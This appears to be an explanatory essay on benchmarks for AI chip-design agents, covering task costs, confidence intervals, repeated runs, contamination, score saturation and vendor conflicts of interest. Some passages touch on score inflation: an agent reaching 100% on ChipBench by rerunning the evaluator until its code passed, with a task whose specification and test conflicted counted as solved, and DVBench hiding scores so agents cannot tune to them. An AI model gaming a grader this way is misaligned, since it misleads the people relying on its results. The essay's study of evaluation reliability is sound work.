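The 95 tasks in *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 19 experts three months to produce. In each task, an agent receives the specification of a chip design and must build a complete test environment for it. The team chose the designs from about 51,000 code repositories. For each one, experts completed the specification and wrote a list of features, a test plan and a working testbench. Each task also needed ten faulty versions of the design, to check whether the agent's testbench would catch them. If all 19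 experts worked full time, the tasks took 57 months of expert work, or about 0.6 months each. They cover only verification, so a task covering a whole product could easily take longer to produce.

A reference design can take a lot of work to prepare. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuild 18 hidden circuits by experimenting on their pins, and the grader compares the speed, power and area of each result with those of a reference. An inefficient reference would make every agent look good, so the benchmark's designers optimised theirs, for example by stopping the clock in idle parts of the circuit. They also prepared 2,808 hidden tests. Licences rule out some candidate designs, including five of the 40 boards considered for *EDA Bench*.

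Attempts are slow too. Hsu (2026) had Claude take a chip from a written specification to a layout in 2 hours 34 minutes on one workstation. At that rate, the 396 runs on IC-Atlas would take 42 days on the same workstation.

### What 35 tasks can establish

Suppose an agent passes 24 of 35 tasks, or 69%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin on a pass rate, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

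where p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 24/35 and n = 35, it runs from about 52% to 81%. The agent might fail nearly half of all similar tasks, or fewer than one in five. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 330 tasks.

Weighting the tasks can widen the margin of error further. In *EDA Bench*, the hardest boards count five times as much as the easiest. If all the task scores vary equally, the 35 weighted tasks give about as much precision as 30 unweighted ones.

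Two agents can be easier to compare when they attempt the same tasks, as they do in Wang and colleagues' *AIChipBench*. Tasks that both agents pass or both fail don't favour either one. Suppose agent A passes 24 tasks and agent B passes 18. If A passed everything B did and six more, two equally good agents would produce such a one-sided split only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). If instead A passed eight tasks that B failed and B passed two that A failed, equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

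When each agent gets one attempt per task, a lead of fewer than six tasks can't meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, however big the benchmark is. The top two scores on *DVBench* are 21.05% for GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness and 16.84% for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. That is a lead of four tasks, 20 against 16, so it could well be luck.

### Running the same tasks again

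Repeated attempts remove one kind of luck, which is whether an agent happened to have a good or bad run. They don't remove the luck in which tasks the designers picked. For n tasks with k attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

B/n + W/(nk),

where B is the variance of the true pass rate from task to task, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts shrink only the second term.

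Take B = 0.12 and W = 0.095, which are invented but fit an agent that passes about 69% of the time.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total runs | 95% margin for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 35 | ±15.4 points |
| 35 | 10 | 350 | ±11.9 points |
| 35 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±11.5 points |
| 70 | 1 | 70 | ±10.9 points |

In this example, trying 70 tasks once is better than trying 35 tasks any number of times. Repetition is still useful for measuring how reliably an agent does these particular 35 tasks. Ten attempts at each task cut the margin of error for that measurement from about 10 points to 3.

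On the speed track of *AIChipBench*, each agent attempted each of four designs 96 times. Those 384 attempts are enough to measure an agent's success rate on those designs to within about 5 points. But all four designs are hardware for running language models, so the results are weak evidence of how well an agent would design a motor controller or a radio.

### Which designs become tasks

The Wilson interval assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work people care about, but they never are, because a design has to be available, legal to share and practical to grade. *ChiProgramBench* includes only part of NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator, because the full design is too large to verify with open-source tools. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) uses 11 tasks, some with smaller workloads to save simulation time. Qian and colleagues kept a design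 only if their own experts' testbench covered more than 90% of it on every measure, which leaves out designs the experts could not test that thoroughly.

These choices can shift a score by more than its margin of error. An agent that designs 80% of digital boards correctly but only 30% of radio boards would average 74% on a benchmark with 31 digital boards and four radio boards. At a company whose work is split evenly between the two types, it would succeed 55% of the time. Separate scores for each type would be more useful to the company, but four radio boards are too few for a reliable estimate.

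### How a score ages

A score can age simply because models improve. An old score then describes agents nobody uses, and once most agents pass nearly every task, the benchmark can't rank them. The six-task rule gives a rough point at which this happens. On VerilogEval, the early test of writing small circuit modules, once a system has passed 151 of the 156 problems, no later system can beat it by six.

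Solutions also become public. *ChiProgramBench* packages each task with its reference solution, which makes the grader easier to check. If the package goes online, its solution can end up in the next model's training data.

Training on similar tasks is harder to judge, because it can teach a real skill. For example, writing reference models is one of the three kinds of task in *ChipBench*, and Semiconductor Engineering reported that the benchmark came with a tool that generates training data for it. A developer who uses the tool may get a better model, or one that has mostly learned the benchmark's style.

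Fresh tasks of the same kind can separate improvement in ability from familiarity with the public tasks. Suppose an old model scores 40% on the public tasks and 38% on fresh ones, while a new model scores 80% and 55%. The new model gained 17 points on tasks it can't have seen. The other 23 points of its 40-point gain on the public tasks probably come from familiarity with them.

### From 97% to 16.6%

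In January 2025, ChipAgents (2025) announced that its agent had passed 152 of VerilogEval's 156 problems, or 97.4%, compared with 94.2% for Nvidia's VerilogCoder, a lead of five problems and one short of the minimum. In a tutorial that year at DVCon Taiwan, a verification conference, ChipAgents advertised 99.4%, which would leave one problem unsolved. These figures come from ChipAgents, which sells the agent. Yu and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the existing tests were saturated, but they had a reason to say so because they were introducing a replacement.

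Their replacement, *ChipBench*, began with a best score of 31% for writing modules. By June, *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) reported 100% on *ChipBench* for an agent using GPT-5.3, counting as solved one task whose specification and test conflicted. The agent could run the evaluator, revise its code and try again until a version passed, so the rise over five months doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. Even so, the plain pass rate may soon have little room left to rise.

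*EEBench*, the board-design test from atopile's developers, left more room for scores to rise in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 points, and Posch reports that it was cheaper and faster than Claude Opus 5. If the 10 points are a 95% margin, a later model with a similar margin would need about 83% to be clearly better, though comparing the two models task by task could detect a smaller difference. Only about two such 14-point gains fit between 69% and 100%, so this benchmark could also stop separating the best models fairly soon.

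On October 14, 2026, Nvidia and ChipAgents released Build-A-Chip-Bench, whose tasks start with a workload and end with a finished layout. *AnalogLayoutWorld* cites the announcement, *Introducing Build-A-Chip-Bench: From workload specification to GDS*, by Gunukula, Wang and Zhang of ChipAgents. A task of this kind might specify a matrix multiplication and leave the agent to choose the number of multipliers, the size of the memory and everything that follows from those choices.

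VerilogEval tests one step, writing RTL from a description. Build-A-Chip-Bench adds the architecture before that step and the physical design after it. The Information reported that the best agent scored 16.6% on Build-A-Chip-Bench. About a year earlier, ChipAgents had advertised 99.4% on VerilogEval. The two scores come from different agents and scoring methods, so the gap doesn't measure how much difficulty the extra stages add.

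The margin of error on the 16.6% score depends heavily on the number of tasks, which the summary by 华尔街见闻 doesn't give. If the score were a simple pass rate, its 95% confidence interval would be about 7% to 34% with 30 tasks and about 13% to 21% with 300.

### Ways to keep a benchmark useful

Benchmark designers have several remedies, and each has its own price.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
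|---|---|---|
| Keep tasks or answers private | New expert work, and a service to run the tests | Outsiders can't easily check the grader |
| Generate variants of a design | A lot of work per design, little per variant | Variants share the same quirks |
| Add new designs regularly | Checking every batch | Old and new scores come from different tasks |
| Write a harder version | New tasks, references and graders | Every agent may fail |
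| Share the upkeep | Coordination between members | Open tasks can enter training data |

*DVBench* keeps its answers private. The agent never sees the RTL of the design it is testing, the experts' documents or the ten faulty versions. It can run simulations through a service that returns errors and waveforms but no score, so it can debug its work without tuning it to the score. However, the original designs came from GitHub, so a model may remember some of them. Qian and colleagues say that the newly written material substantially reduces the risk of contamination, which is reasonable, but some risk remains.

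Generated variants stretch expert work further. In their reverse-engineering benchmark, Zhou and colleagues plan to turn 8 to 12 families of original designs into 60 to 100 tasks, at sizes from about 1,000 to 50,000 cells. These won't be worth 60 to 100 independent tasks, because an agent that understands one member of a family will probably do well on the others. If there are m variants per family and their results have a correlation of r, the effective number of tasks is

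n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If scores on tasks in the same family have a correlation of 0.5, 80 tasks in ten families give about as much information as 18 independent tasks. Adding variants of existing tasks protects well against memorised answers, but it provides much less new information than adding tasks on other kinds of hardware.

*NotSoTiny* (Kestor, 2025) instead describes a benchmark that takes in new designs from Tiny Tapeout, a project through which many people put small designs on a shared chip. An automated process removes duplicates, checks that the designs are correct and adds new ones on Tiny Tapeout's release schedule. This is much cheaper than commissioning tasks from experts, but it depends on a community that keeps producing designs, and no such supply exists for large commercial chips. A new batch may also be easier than the last. Testing the same old model on every batch would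 show how much of a change in scores comes from the tasks.

A harder version of a benchmark gives scores room to rise again, but sometimes pushes them too close to zero. If every agent passes zero or one task, the benchmark ranks them as poorly as one that every agent has mastered. Designers can avoid this by keeping some easier tasks, as *DVBench* does with five levels of difficulty.

LBC-bench is meant to share the work of maintaining benchmarks among organisations. Berke (2026) announced it in July, in *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard*, for the Silicon Integration Initiative (Si2), a non-profit with about 70 corporate members from the chip industry. A coalition of companies and universities within Si2 maintains the public leaderboard and extends the problem sets. Anyone can submit results, and badges mark those that have been independently verified. The leaderboard began with CVDP,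 so it does not yet include whole-product tasks, which are more expensive to maintain. Because the code is open, outsiders can rerun an evaluation before they trust a score, but the problems are also available for training.

### Who runs the tests

Many of these benchmarks come from companies with something to sell. Nvidia hosts CVDP and promotes its Nemotron 3 Ultra model as the leading open model on CVDP when it runs in Nvidia's own agent. Members of the team at Agentrys, which is building chip-design agents, helped create VerilogEval and CVDP, according to *Agentrys*, ICCAD's profile of the company as a conference sponsor.

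ChipAgents and Nvidia, the two organisers of Build-A-Chip-Bench, have closer ties. In July 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that ChipAgents had raised another $60 million and was expanding its partnership with Nvidia to include developing a specialised model for chip design. That model may therefore end up competing on the benchmark the two companies organise. William Wang, ChipAgents' chief executive, declined both then and in October to say whether Nvidia is an investor.

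None of this is evidence that the scores are false. These companies employ people who know what chip designers do, and few others would pay for the work. Their interests are more likely to affect which tasks they include and which results they advertise. A startup whose agent is as good as a rival's has a 97% chance of leading on at least one of five benchmarks (1 − 0.5⁵, ignoring ties), and it can advertise that one.

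Low chip-design scores for general-purpose agents can also help companies sell specialised ones, and NovaSilicon, a Shanghai startup, makes that pitch directly. 机器之心's *自研Agent两场实测均分超过GPT-6，NovaSilicon首提CDK，Fabless之后是Designless？* (2026) reports that in the company's own papers its agents averaged 0.815 on analogue layout, against 0.748 for GPT-6 Astra, and scored about 1.9 times as high as Astra at arranging the blocks of a chip. Because NovaSilicon builds chip-design experience into its system, the comparison may help a customer choose between the two products, but it is weak evidence about what the underlying models know.

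Vendors could supply tasks and tools, while someone who sells neither agents nor design software chooses the hidden tasks and publishes every result. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the benchmark would still depend on vendors. *DVBench*, for example, runs on VCS, a commercial simulator from Synopsys, which also sells chip-design agents.
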